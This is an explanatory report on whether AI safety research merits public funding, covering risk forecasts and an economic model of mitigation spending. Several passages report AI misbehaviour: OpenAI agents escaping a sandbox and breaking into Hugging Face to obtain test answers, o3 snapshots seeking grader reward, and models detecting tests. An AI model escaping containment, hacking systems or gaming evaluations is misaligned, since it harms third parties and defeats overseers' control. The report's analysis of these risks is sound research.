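# AI safety research as a global priority: the case for public funding, the measures proposed and the objections

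## What AI safety research is and what making it a priority would mean

AI safety research aims to make AI systems less likely to cause serious harm by accident, through misuse or by acting against their developers' intentions, while capability research aims to make them able to do more. Both now centre on general-purpose AI, meaning models that can write text, produce software, answer scientific questions and carry out tasks on a computer. A few companies, known as frontier developers, train the most capable models. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which drew on more than 100 experts, estimates that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

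AI safety needs a separate field because of how developers build these models. Engineers set up a neural network, a large web of simple calculating units, and a training program adjusts the connections between the units until the network produces good outputs on an enormous set of examples. Nobody writes out the model's behaviour as a list of instructions. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, "We specify how models learn, but not what they learn." A company can therefore sell a model to millions of people without being sure what it will do in situations its training did not cover.

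### The main kinds of work

Alignment is the work of getting an AI system to pursue what its developers and users intend. Much of the difficulty lies in reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a grader scores a model's answers and the training program strengthens whatever earned a high score. As long as the grader rewards good work, a model that has learned to do the job behaves the same as one that has learned to please the grader. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) describes a way to tell them apart. The experimenters trained models further on invented documents about what the grader rewards, so that the grader's supposed preferences conflicted with those of users or developers, and then counted how often the models' behaviour matched each party's preferences. Successive snapshots of OpenAI's o3 model often did what the grader supposedly preferred,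 and did so more as training went on. The snapshots came from a run without safety training, so the result concerns the effect of reinforcement learning alone, not the behaviour of the product that customers used.

Interpretability research studies what a model has learned and what produces its behaviour by looking inside the model as well as at its outputs. A language model turns words into long lists of numbers, called activations, and then turns numbers back into words. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) presents a method for translating activations into readable text. When Anthropic used the method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release, the translations suggested that the model had sometimes recognised that it was being tested, although its written output gave no sign of it. The method is promising, but Barez and colleagues doubt whether current work on models' inner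 mechanisms is enough to deal with the failures that ordinary testing misses.

Ordinary testing of an AI system, before or after release, is called evaluation. It measures what the system can do or tends to do. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is an AI safety institute, a government body that tests advanced models and does or funds safety research. Its staff built a simulated company network of about 20 machines. Attacking it requires 32 steps, which they estimate would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. UK AISI reported that a version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. The models worked alone in these tests. The institute also commissioned a randomised trial, RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, to measure how much AI access helps attackers of modest skill.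 In the trial, 157 people attempted cybersecurity challenges.

Safeguards against misuse are meant to stop users from doing harm with a model that works as designed. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but users can sometimes get round a refusal by rephrasing the request or breaking it into smaller steps, as Bengio and colleagues note. A more durable approach is to filter material relevant to weapons out of the training data, so that the model never learns it. Filtering matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download and retrain. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), a research agenda with contributors from 13 countries, describes careful filtering as currently the hardest safeguard to remove after release.

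The newest branch is the oversight of AI agents, systems that plan and carry out multi-step tasks with little or no human supervision. One method is a monitor that checks an agent's actions and halts it when something looks wrong. Another is the sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain an agent's mistakes. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) describes a sandbox failure that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026. Two of OpenAI's models had escaped a test environment, reached the open internet through a previously unknown software flaw, and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get the answers to the test they were taking. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI linked it to its own testing.

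People disagree about what the field includes. Casper and Mindermann confine their agenda to technical work, though in 2026 they made "societal resilience" a separate category, which includes patching critical infrastructure faster and preparing for incidents that prevention fails to stop. In The Elders' *Governments must act now to manage AI for the public good* (2026), a group of former heads of government, Nobel laureates and AI researchers asks for a much broader definition of "AI safety" that takes in social, political and economic impact. They count surveillance and the electricity use of data centres among the urgent harms. A budget for "AI safety" could therefore fund very different work under the two definitions. This report uses the narrower one.

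### Three routes to catastrophe

In this literature, a global catastrophe is an event that kills a large part of humanity, although authors set different thresholds. AI could contribute to one in three ways.

The most familiar risk is misuse, in which someone uses an AI system to do deliberate harm on a scale they could not have managed without it, for instance by getting expert help with a biological weapon. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices build such a weapon.

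Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop AI systems that act against their interests. It does not require a malicious user. Bengio and colleagues judged in February 2026 that the systems of the time lacked the capabilities to cause it but were improving in relevant ones, such as autonomous operation. Their evidence stopped at the end of 2025, before the break-in at Hugging Face. That incident falls well short of loss of control because people stopped the intrusion. However, the models had got past the barrier meant to contain them, and the victims were the first to notice.

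The remaining route is the interaction of many systems and institutions, even if none is faulty on its own. AI agents at different firms might trigger one another's actions faster than staff can follow. Competing companies might each cut testing a little because the others have, and Bengio and colleagues already see pressure to put speed ahead of risk management. Frontier developers also increasingly use AI to oversee AI, and Casper and Mindermann warn that the developers' staff may struggle to verify that oversight. This is the vaguest of the routes, and it is the hardest one in which to explain how disruption would lead to mass death.

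Work on one route to harm does little to prevent another. If alignment means doing what the user wants, a perfectly aligned system would help a terrorist. Filtering weapons information out of the training data does not stop an agent from escaping a sandbox. A laboratory can test a single model thoroughly without learning how a thousand copies will behave among a thousand competitors.

### From the 2015 letter to the appeals of 2026

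The demand began as a request for research in January 2015, when AI scientists published an open letter, the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), recommending more work on ensuring that increasingly capable systems do what people want. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge counted over 70 AI scientists and safety researchers among the first signatories in its announcement, *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015). By the time *AI Magazine* printed *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, nearly 7,000 people had signed the letter. It contains no mention of extinction and no request to governments. The money that followed was private. Four days after the centre's announcement, Elon Musk pledged $10 million for research grants, according to the campaign group Stop Killer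 Robots.

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published the one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*. It holds that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" alongside other dangers to whole societies, such as pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers signed it, according to HOLO's *AI Poses Extinction Risk, Industry Leaders Warn in Open Letter*. They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, Bill Gates, a US congressman and professors from Chinese universities. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) noted the conspicuous absence of anyone from Meta's leadership. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) pointed out that Yann LeCun, who had signed the 2015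 letter as head of Facebook's AI laboratory, did not sign this one.

The sentence does not specify any measures, how much to spend or who should pay. It does not mention research, so a signatory could have had in mind grants, licensing, a treaty or a halt to development. Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, told the *New York Times* that the statement was kept brief to unite experts who might disagree on specifics, HOLO reported. In the press release, he asked for the same level of effort that the world had made on nuclear war, but again gave no figure.

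A statement that vague attracts wide but uneven agreement. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) collected the polls that used its exact wording. In July 2023, 70% of 1,001 US voters agreed with it, compared with about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates in 2024. Kestin and Soares also polled the audience at their Harvard book talk in March 2026. Of the 89 respondents, who had chosen to attend an event about AI wiping out humanity, 93% agreed before the talk and 96% after. The statement mentions no trade-offs with taxes, hospitals or growth, so the polls are poor evidence of what anyone would give up.

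Later appeals supplied some of the missing details. In October 2023 leading researchers asked companies and governments to devote at least a third of their AI research and development funding to safety and ethical use, according to a Reuters report published by Asharq Al-Awsat as *Governments, Firms Should Spend More on AI Safety, Top Researchers Say*. By 2026 the requests went well beyond research. In a July letter, more than 200 people, over half of them economists, asked for "incentives, guardrails, and institutions", according to SiliconANGLE's *Prominent economists, tech executives call for new regulatory approach to AI* (2026). Later that month more than 1,200 employees of AI companies asked Washington to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing development, should that become necessary, as Nolan reported. In September the legislators behind three state laws on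 frontier AI called the recent run of incidents a "warning shot" in the New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026).

### What "priority" can mean

All these people could say that they want AI safety to be a priority, and they would mean at least three different things.

By making AI safety research a priority, some people mean giving it official attention, such as having ministers who follow the test results, civil servants who know the subject, and a place on the agenda when heads of government meet. This costs little public money, and governments have already done some of it. The governments at the 2023 Bletchley Park summit commissioned the series of reports that Bengio chairs.

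Others mean public money, and whether they ask for a share of spending or a fixed sum matters as much as the amount. If safety received a third of AI research and development funding, its budget would grow whenever capability spending did. Britain has instead set a fixed sum, an additional £120 million for its AI Security Institute, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* in October 2026.

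In the most demanding sense, making safety a priority means giving it precedence when it conflicts with growth, scientific progress or an advantage over a rival state. The 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence*, hosted by the Future of Life Institute, takes this position by calling for a ban on developing AI far beyond human ability until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it.

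A government can grant one of these without the others. British ministers defended their £120 million by arguing that the country will get the economic benefits of AI only if its infrastructure, public services and businesses can withstand AI-enabled threats. They funded safety, but growth remained their aim. The 2023 statement is good evidence that its signatories wanted attention, but weak evidence for any particular budget. It is no evidence for precedence, since governments do not let pandemics or nuclear war, the risks it names alongside AI, override every other aim.

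### The argument in five premises

The case for public funding needs more than a worried expert. It rests on five premises.

1. **The risk is large enough to matter.** This does not require catastrophe to be likely. The median AI researcher in a 2023 survey put the chance of human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment at 5%, a figure that Kestin and Soares cite, and people accept far smaller risks as grounds for spending on aircraft or dams.

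2. **Research can reduce it.** Even people in the field qualify this one. Casper and Mindermann observe that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and that better methods will not be enough unless developers have stronger reasons to use them.

3. **Companies and single states will provide too little of that research.** The reasoning is that safety knowledge is a public good: it benefits everyone whether or not they paid, so each party is tempted to leave the cost to others. Paris Peace Forum and CeSIA (2026), the second of them a French AI safety centre, make this argument for trusted evidence on AI-enabled cyber risk. Against it stands the fact that companies do a good deal of safety research already, Anthropic's translation of activations being one example. The dispute is about how much they would do unprompted, and whether they would share it.

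4. **The benefit exceeds the cost, including what the money could do elsewhere.** A grant for alignment is a grant that does not go to vaccines. The cost also includes capability spillover, the advance in AI capability that safety research causes as a side effect.

5. **Governments can spend the money well.** They might instead back the wrong projects, fail to hire people whom companies pay far more, or fund work that would have happened anyway.

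Which policies a reader has reason to support depends on which of these premises they accept. Someone who accepts the first premise but rejects the second has a reason to slow AI development but no reason to fund laboratories. Someone who accepts the first four but distrusts governments as funders might prefer requiring developers to pay for the research. Even a reader who thinks the catastrophic risk is negligible could still want public evaluations, because they are useful against ordinary hackers.

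How many of the premises are needed depends on what "priority" means. The case for official attention requires little more than the first. The case for public money requires all five if the reason for spending it is to prevent catastrophe. The case for precedence requires a further judgement, not covered by the five, that the safety gained is worth the growth, or the lead over a rival, that a country would give up for it.

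## How likely an AI catastrophe is

No AI system has yet caused a global catastrophe, so nobody can estimate the probability of one from past cases, as insurers do with floods. Budget officials still need a range of estimates, because the case for funding depends on the risk being large enough to matter.

One starting point is Laplace's law of succession, a formula that gives an event that has not occurred in n trials a 1/(n + 2) chance of occurring on the next. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a research agenda, notes that a naive use of the formula puts the chance of human extinction in the coming century at around 1% at most. Counting 100 centuries without extinction gives 1/102, or about 1%, and counting the roughly 3,000 centuries for which *Homo sapiens* has existed gives 0.03%. If only centuries with highly capable AI count as trials, there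 have been none, and the formula gives one half, as it always does without data. The result therefore depends almost entirely on what one counts as a trial. Most past centuries also contained only natural hazards, whereas any extinction this century would very probably come from human activity.

Other ways to estimate the likelihood of an AI catastrophe are to ask people who have thought about the question and to look at how present systems behave. Neither gives a precise figure, but together they narrow the range.

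### What forecasters have answered

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest survey, conducted in October 2023. The survey went to about 18,500 researchers who had published at one of six leading AI venues, and 2,778 replied. Randomly chosen groups received different versions of a question about the probability of AI "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

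| Cause named in the question | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

The means are far above the medians because a minority of respondents gave very high numbers. Unlike "global catastrophe", the wording includes a future where people survive but have permanently lost power, and it excludes a disaster that kills a billion people and spares the rest.

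Superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in forecasting contests, give much lower figures. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which superforecasters and specialists debated such risks for months, but the debate barely brought their estimates closer. The median superforecaster put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median specialist put it at 3%. For an AI catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity, the medians were 2.13% and 12%.

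Other estimates fall between these figures or far outside them. On Metaculus, a public forecasting site, the mean forecast for human extinction or near-extinction by 2100 was 5% in March 2026. AI accounted for about 3 of those 5 percentage points, according to an updated version of *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025). The term "p(doom)" is the field's slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe. In 2020, the philosopher Toby Ord estimated the risk from all causes at one in six, with AI contributing about 10 percentage points. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) opens with the extreme estimates, 99% from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy and effectively zero from Yann LeCun.

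### Why the answers differ

Part of the spread comes from how the questions were asked. In the table above, the question about losing control drew a higher median than the question about AI advances in general, although losing control is only one of the ways in which AI advances could end in extinction. No one could consistently hold both views. Grace and colleagues found a similar inconsistency in the forecast dates. Respondents' combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but did not give the same chance for every *occupation* until 2116. In a related experiment that Grace and colleagues cite, college graduates' estimates of AI extinction risk differed by nearly six orders of magnitude, depending on whether the question came with examples of other unlikely events. Specialists' answers may vary less, but a survey median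 of 5% is clearly less precise than a measured 5%.

Poll results also depend on who is asked. When Kestin and Soares put a similar question to the audience of their Harvard event, the median answer rose from the 40–60% band before the talk to the 60–80% band afterwards. Among people who knew little of the subject, 60% raised their estimate and nobody lowered it, while none of the ten self-described experts raised theirs. An hour of argument can evidently change newcomers' estimates a lot, which is a reason to discount any poll of people who have just heard one side.

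The role of expertise is harder to interpret. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* reports that many skilled AI researchers have had little exposure to the basic ideas of AI safety, and Grace and colleagues found that respondents who had thought more about AI risk tended to give higher estimates. This may be because the arguments persuade people who study them, or because people who are already worried are more likely to study them. The surveys cannot separate the two explanations.

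Some of the disagreement, however, is about what is likely to happen. In a small study, METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and the Forecasting Research Institute asked 8 AI forecasting specialists and 10 superforecasters about four extreme events, including a disaster on the scale of COVID-19 and a halving of the world's energy use within a year. The specialists' median probability was above 18% for every event, while the superforecasters' was below 0.5%.

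The two groups were much closer on AI progress itself. Asked to suppose that AI could outdo human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month, the specialists gave a 20.5% chance that progress would triple in pace by 2029, and the superforecasters gave 18%. Both groups gave higher estimates of disaster when they assumed the tripling would happen, but the gap between them remained. The specialists mostly took such a speed-up to mean that AI would match people in all areas and transform the physical economy. The superforecasters expected physical obstacles and human intervention to hinder this. The medians are fragile because there were so few participants and some of their estimates differed by several orders of magnitude, so the groups' reasons are more useful than their numbers.

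More recent forecasts also suggest that timing is not the main dispute. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a survey from April and May 2026 on when a commercial AI system will outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. Assuming such a system arrives this century, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

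Both groups have reason to doubt their forecasts of how fast AI will progress. In the same survey, the median prediction in each group was that by the end of 2026 AI would complete software tasks about three and a half hours long with 80% success. A model had passed three hours before the survey closed. Kestin and Soares point out that AI reached a standard sufficient to win the International Mathematical Olympiad more than a decade earlier than forecasters had predicted. These errors are a reason to expect capable systems sooner than the medians imply, but they are weaker evidence about catastrophe, which nobody has a track record of predicting.

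### What present systems show

Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which capabilities advance quickly while evidence about risks emerges slowly, so a government can adopt a bad measure too early or wait too long for proof. They consider it plausible that progress up to 2030 will slow, continue at its recent rate or accelerate dramatically. They also find that models now distinguish tests from real use more often. A clean test result is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it would have been a few years ago.

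The best-known measure of AI capability is METR's time horizon, the length of task a model can complete in half its attempts, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In March 2025 the longest horizon of any model was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the measure in November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles about every 3.6 months. If that pace held for a year, the horizon would grow about tenfold.

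The trend is based mostly on software problems with answers that a computer can check. METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The newest models did reach "borderline above the bar" on this task, up from clearly below it a year earlier. Another limitation of the trend is that METR mostly estimated the human completion times in the new set of tasks, as Faisal notes.

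*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), by a blogger writing as ErnestScribbler, reworked an earlier version of the analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) reports a far larger discrepancy with the companies' own data. At 80% success, it finds that estimates built on METR's chart are 33 times the horizon OpenAI sees in its internal work and 41 times Google's. Errors in timing people are too small to explain this. The more likely explanation is that benchmark tasks are specified more neatly than ordinary work. The trend is therefore good evidence that AI is improving rapidly, but poor evidence of what a model could currently do in a ministry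 or a laboratory.

A shortfall would matter most in AI research itself, since systems that improve their successors could shorten the time available for safety work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) rests on unusually close access to the company. Its central estimate, as summarised by Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), is that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval from 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution probably explains most of the increase. Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR acknowledges that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

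A catastrophe through loss of control requires not only rapid AI progress but also systems that pursue something their developers did not intend, and the evidence for the second condition is weaker. The reward-seeking experiments on OpenAI's o3 support one step in the argument for concern, that reinforcement learning can teach a model to seek reward instead of doing its task. They do not show a model forming long-term plans or seeking power. They also leave open whether reward-seeking survives safety training, which is the more important question for products.

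The break-in at Hugging Face showed the problem outside the laboratory. AI agents attacked another company to get the answers to a test, which is roughly what one would expect of systems trained into pursuing the score instead of the task. The episode was serious enough for METR to investigate for itself how the agents behaved, reasoned and collaborated. It shows that capable agents can cross a boundary without anybody asking them to. But their aim was narrow and nobody died. Predicting a global catastrophe from this episode requires assuming that later systems will have broader aims, hide better and outmatch the people trying to stop them.

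### The case that the risk is small or unknowable

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor say they think the argument for worry fails at this last step. They compare AI to electricity. Inventing a method is quick, but building useful products on it takes longer, and reorganising firms and institutions around those products takes longest. Redesigning factories around the electric motor took decades. Where mistakes are dangerous, as in medicine, regulation and liability slow adoption further. People therefore have time to notice failures while the stakes are still modest.

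Narayanan and Kapoor also separate intelligence from power. A system can be very clever and still control nothing until someone gives it access to money, machinery or weapons. Organisations already know how to limit unreliable agents, whether people or machines: they restrict permissions, audit decisions, install circuit breakers and keep the ability to switch things off. On this view, an AI could misread its goal and destroy the world only if people gave enormous power to a system that had never shown its poor judgement in a lesser job. Narayanan and Kapoor do not deny that AI can do harm, but they regard catastrophic misalignment as speculative and prefer resilience to policies built around superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. Kapoor was unsurprised that models did worse on METR's open-ended tasks, Newsroom America reports.

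The argument is strong where adoption is slow, which covers most of the economy. It is weaker for a developer that uses AI to do AI research, because the developer does not have to wait for hospitals or regulators. The assessment of Anthropic suggests that this use is already speeding up the research. The argument is also weaker for a criminal who wants help with a weapon, because the criminal does not need institutions to reorganise. The Hugging Face episode offers evidence on both sides. The sandbox, which was just the sort of control on which Narayanan and Kapoor rely, failed, but another organisation's ordinary defences caught the intruders, as their account would predict.

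The philosopher David Thorstad disputes another assumption behind many arguments for extreme risk, that there will be an intelligence explosion. In this scenario, AI improves AI faster and faster until it far surpasses people. In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, Thorstad argues that this would require growth to keep accelerating for a long time, despite several forces that normally slow it. Good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. A process with many parts can go only as fast as its slowest part. Energy and materials run short. On many tasks, such as chess, enormous increases in computing power have produced only steady gains in performance. Since sustained acceleration is unusual, Thorstad thinks proponents of an intelligence explosion need a much stronger argument than they have given.

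Tom Davidson, a researcher on AI and economic growth, offers a partial reply based on the assessment of Anthropic. *Updates from METR report* (2026) splits the feedback loop into stages. More capable AI adds research labour, which raises total research effort, which in turn produces more capable AI. The loop accelerates only if each round of improvement makes the next one come sooner, even with a fixed stock of computing power. A doubling of speed driven mainly by AI labour rules out the view that a shortage of computing power for experiments would have blocked progress from the start. The shortage could still constrain progress later, which Davidson always thought more plausible, and Davidson calls an intelligence explosion "far from inevitable". The 2026 evidence therefore weakens Thorstad's doubts about *sustained* growth but does not remove them.

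A catastrophe does not strictly require an intelligence explosion. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* considers it conceivable that AI could lead to extinction without reaching human-level intelligence. Someone who agrees with Thorstad should lower their estimate of the risk from loss of control, but has much less reason to lower it for misuse.

The remaining objection is that the estimates themselves are poorly supported. Narayanan and Kapoor argued in a 2024 essay that policymakers should trust a probability if it comes from past frequencies, a tested theory or forecasters with a record on similar questions, and that estimates of the risk of extinction from AI have none of these. Breaking the event into steps can make an estimate less reliable, because uncertainty about each step compounds. Suppose that catastrophe requires four things: developers build a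 system able to defeat human defences, it acquires aims that people would oppose, it escapes control, and the result is mass death. If each step has an 80% chance given the ones before it, the total is 41%. At 50% each it is 6%, and at 20% each it is 0.16%. Few people could justify choosing 50% over 20% for any of these steps, yet the choice changes the total almost fortyfold. One illustrative scenario in *The Economics of p(doom)* gives one step 50% and three others 1% each, for a total of one in two million.

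The objection is right that these estimates are too imprecise to decide whether to fund a programme when the chain gives 6% and the threshold is 5%. But sceptics sometimes overlook that the arithmetic also tends to understate the risk. The steps depend on one another, since a system able to defeat human defences is also more likely to escape control, and people who judge each step separately tend to choose probabilities that are too low. The chain also describes only one route to catastrophe. Misuse and failures among many interacting systems add to the total probability.

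If doubt about the numbers rules out an estimate of 10%, it also rules out the sceptics' own low figures, such as one in two million. A government that declines to estimate the risk still has to set a budget, which means treating the risk as below whatever level would have justified spending more. The workable approach is to consider several estimates and check whether they would lead to different decisions.

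### Taking a range into a decision

The table gives three values that span most of the range of defensible estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction, or something close to it, by 2100. The low value is roughly the superforecasters' median from 2022. The middle value lies between the Metaculus figure and the median answer of AI researchers. The high value is near those researchers' mean for the next hundred years and somewhat above Ord's figure. Because governments budget by the year, the table also shows the yearly chance if the risk were spread evenly over the 74 years from 2026. Hardly anyone expects an even spread, and people who think highly capable systems are close would put more of the risk in the next two decades.

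| Estimate | Chance by 2100 | Yearly chance if spread evenly |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.4% | about 1 in 18,500 |
| Middle | 4% | about 1 in 1,800 |
| High | 15% | about 1 in 450 |

The most useful way to handle the range of estimates is to work out how likely a catastrophe would have to be for each proposed programme to be worth its cost. This threshold depends on the programme's price and effectiveness. If even the low estimate is above the threshold, sceptics and worriers do not need to settle their dispute to decide on that programme. If the threshold falls between the low and middle estimates, the decision depends on how much to trust each estimate.

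An official who has to combine the three estimates should average the probabilities themselves, since expected losses are proportional to them. Weighting all three equally gives about 6.5%. Weights of 60% on the low estimate, 30% on the middle and 10% on the high give about 3%. Even someone who mostly believes the superforecasters ends up well above their number, because a small chance that the pessimists are right adds so much to the average. The method is also easy to abuse, because adding one extreme estimate raises the result considerably. For this reason, the high estimate here comes from a large survey, and the average excludes Yampolskiy's 99%.

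New evidence should shift the weights according to how much more likely it is under one view than another. Suppose an event is three times as likely under the high estimate as under the low one, and one and a half times as likely under the middle estimate as under the low one. If the three start with equal weights, the event raises the average from 6.5% to about 9%. Equally strong evidence in the other direction lowers it to about 4%. Most single incidents and test results are no stronger as evidence than this, so an official whose estimate jumps from 1% to 50% after a week of bad news is overreacting.

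Reward-seeking that persisted after safety training would be a reason to raise the estimated risk of catastrophe, as would agents hiding an escape from several independent monitors. The estimate should also rise if the horizons that companies measure in their own work began to catch up with those on benchmarks, because that would weaken the claim that the gap between the two protects us. On the other side, a stall in AI research for lack of computing power would support Thorstad. Narayanan and Kapoor would gain support if capable agents were widely used for several years and ordinary controls stopped every serious failure early. Good results on safety tests should lower the estimate only a little until evaluators can show that the models did not know they were being tested.

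## How much prevention is worth

Governments already put a price on small reductions in the risk of death. A crash barrier or a limit on air pollution costs money and saves people whom nobody can name in advance, so officials need a figure to compare with the cost. Economists call this figure the value of a statistical life. If each of 10,000 people would pay $1,000 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying this year, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death on average, so the value of a statistical life is $10 million. Researchers estimate what people would pay by asking them or by observing what they do, such as how much extra pay they demand for a dangerous job. Shulman and Thornley report in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that the US Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million, within a range from about $7 million to $16.5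 million.

At $10 million a life, removing a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year of American GDP per head. Some economists have used this calculation to suggest very large budgets for AI safety. But $100,000 is the value of removing the whole risk, which no programme can be sure of doing. A budget also depends on how much of the risk each dollar removes, which is much harder to know.

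### Jones's model

The best-known attempt to calculate a budget is *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), by the Stanford economist Charles Jones. It starts from Covid-19, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP, mostly by staying at home, to limit a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3%. Jones does not argue that 4% was the right amount, but the episode suggests that people will give up a lot of income to avoid a risk of that size, and many experts think the risk from AI is at least as large.

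The model has one representative person, who divides an income y between consumption c and mitigation x, meaning anything bought to lower the risk. At the end of a first period, about ten years long, humanity either dies out, with probability δ(x), or survives. More mitigation makes δ smaller. Survivors enjoy the rest of their lives, which are worth V, and a discount factor β scales V down because it lies in the future. The person chooses x to make this sum as large as possible:

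u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × βV, where c + x = y

Here u(c) is the well-being that consumption brings. The best choice satisfies what economists call a first-order condition:

u′(c) = −δ′(x) × βV

The left side is the well-being lost by giving up one more dollar of consumption. The right side is the fall in the chance of extinction which that dollar buys, multiplied by the value of the life ahead. While the right side is larger, the person should keep moving money into mitigation. Jones rearranges the condition so that it gives s, the share of income to spend:

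s / (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Jones uses 0.01, so 1% more spending lowers the risk by a hundredth of a percent of its own size. Jones sets the risk at 1% over the next two decades. The value of life is measured in years of consumption. Dividing $10 million by the $56,000 that the average American consumed in 2023 gives about 180 years. Multiplying the three inputs gives 0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%. Since Jones regards all three as low, the rule of thumb is to spend at least 1.8% of GDP.

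The full model replaces the fixed effectiveness figure with diminishing returns, and some of the risk remains however much people spend. Jones also ran 10 million simulations, drawing each input at random from a range.

| Input | Baseline | Range in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of extinction with no mitigation | 1% | 0–2% |
| Share of that risk that money can remove | 50% | 0–100% |
| Share of the removable risk that one year's entire GDP would remove | 50% | 0–99% |
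| Value of a statistical life | $10 million | $5–15 million |
| Years until the danger arrives | 10 | 5–20 |

Under the baseline assumptions, spending a whole year's GDP would lower the risk from 1% to 0.75%, as Jones explained in slides for an August 2025 talk on the paper. The person in the model discounts the future by 1% a year and gives no weight to people not yet born.

With these inputs, the best amount to spend is 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, which leaves a risk of 0.67%. Halving the initial risk to 0.5% lowers the best share to 8.3%, and so does halving the value of life. If money can remove only a fifth of the risk, the best share is 5.9%. More effective mitigation can also lower it. If spending a year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk instead of 50%, the best share falls to 12.5%, because less money is needed.

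The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP across the simulations. It was 1% or more in 65% of them and zero in 33%. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (2025), the version published as a chapter of *The Economics of Transformative AI*, still concludes that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justifiable in most of the cases considered. In an article for Stanford's business school, Gilson (2026) puts that 1% at more than $310 billion a year.

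### When the best amount is zero

A third of the simulations ended at zero, which is a lot for a model known for its large numbers. Spending nothing is best when even the first dollar buys less than it costs. At that point the person still consumes all of y, so the condition is that u′(y) exceeds −δ′(0) × βV. With Jones's curve, this comes to approximately:

effectiveness × years × willingness to pay < 1

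Effectiveness now means the share of the removable risk that spending a year's GDP would remove, which is 0.5 at baseline, and the period lasts 10 years. Willingness to pay is the most that people would give to remove all of the removable risk. A typical 40-year-old will have 30 years left instead of 40 when the danger arrives, so Jones reduces the value of life from 180 years of consumption to about 120 after discounting. The removable risk is half of a 1% risk, so willingness to pay is 0.005 × 120 = 0.6, or 60% of a year's GDP. Multiplying effectiveness, the number of years and willingness to pay gives 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, well above 1.

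The budget falls to zero if the product falls by more than two-thirds. The product drops to 0.6 if mitigation is a fifth as effective as Jones assumes, or if the removable share of the risk is a fifth as large. It drops to 0.3 if the starting risk is 0.1% instead of 1%. Smaller reductions can also bring the budget to zero in combination. Halving both the effectiveness and the removable share, for example, gives a product of 0.75.

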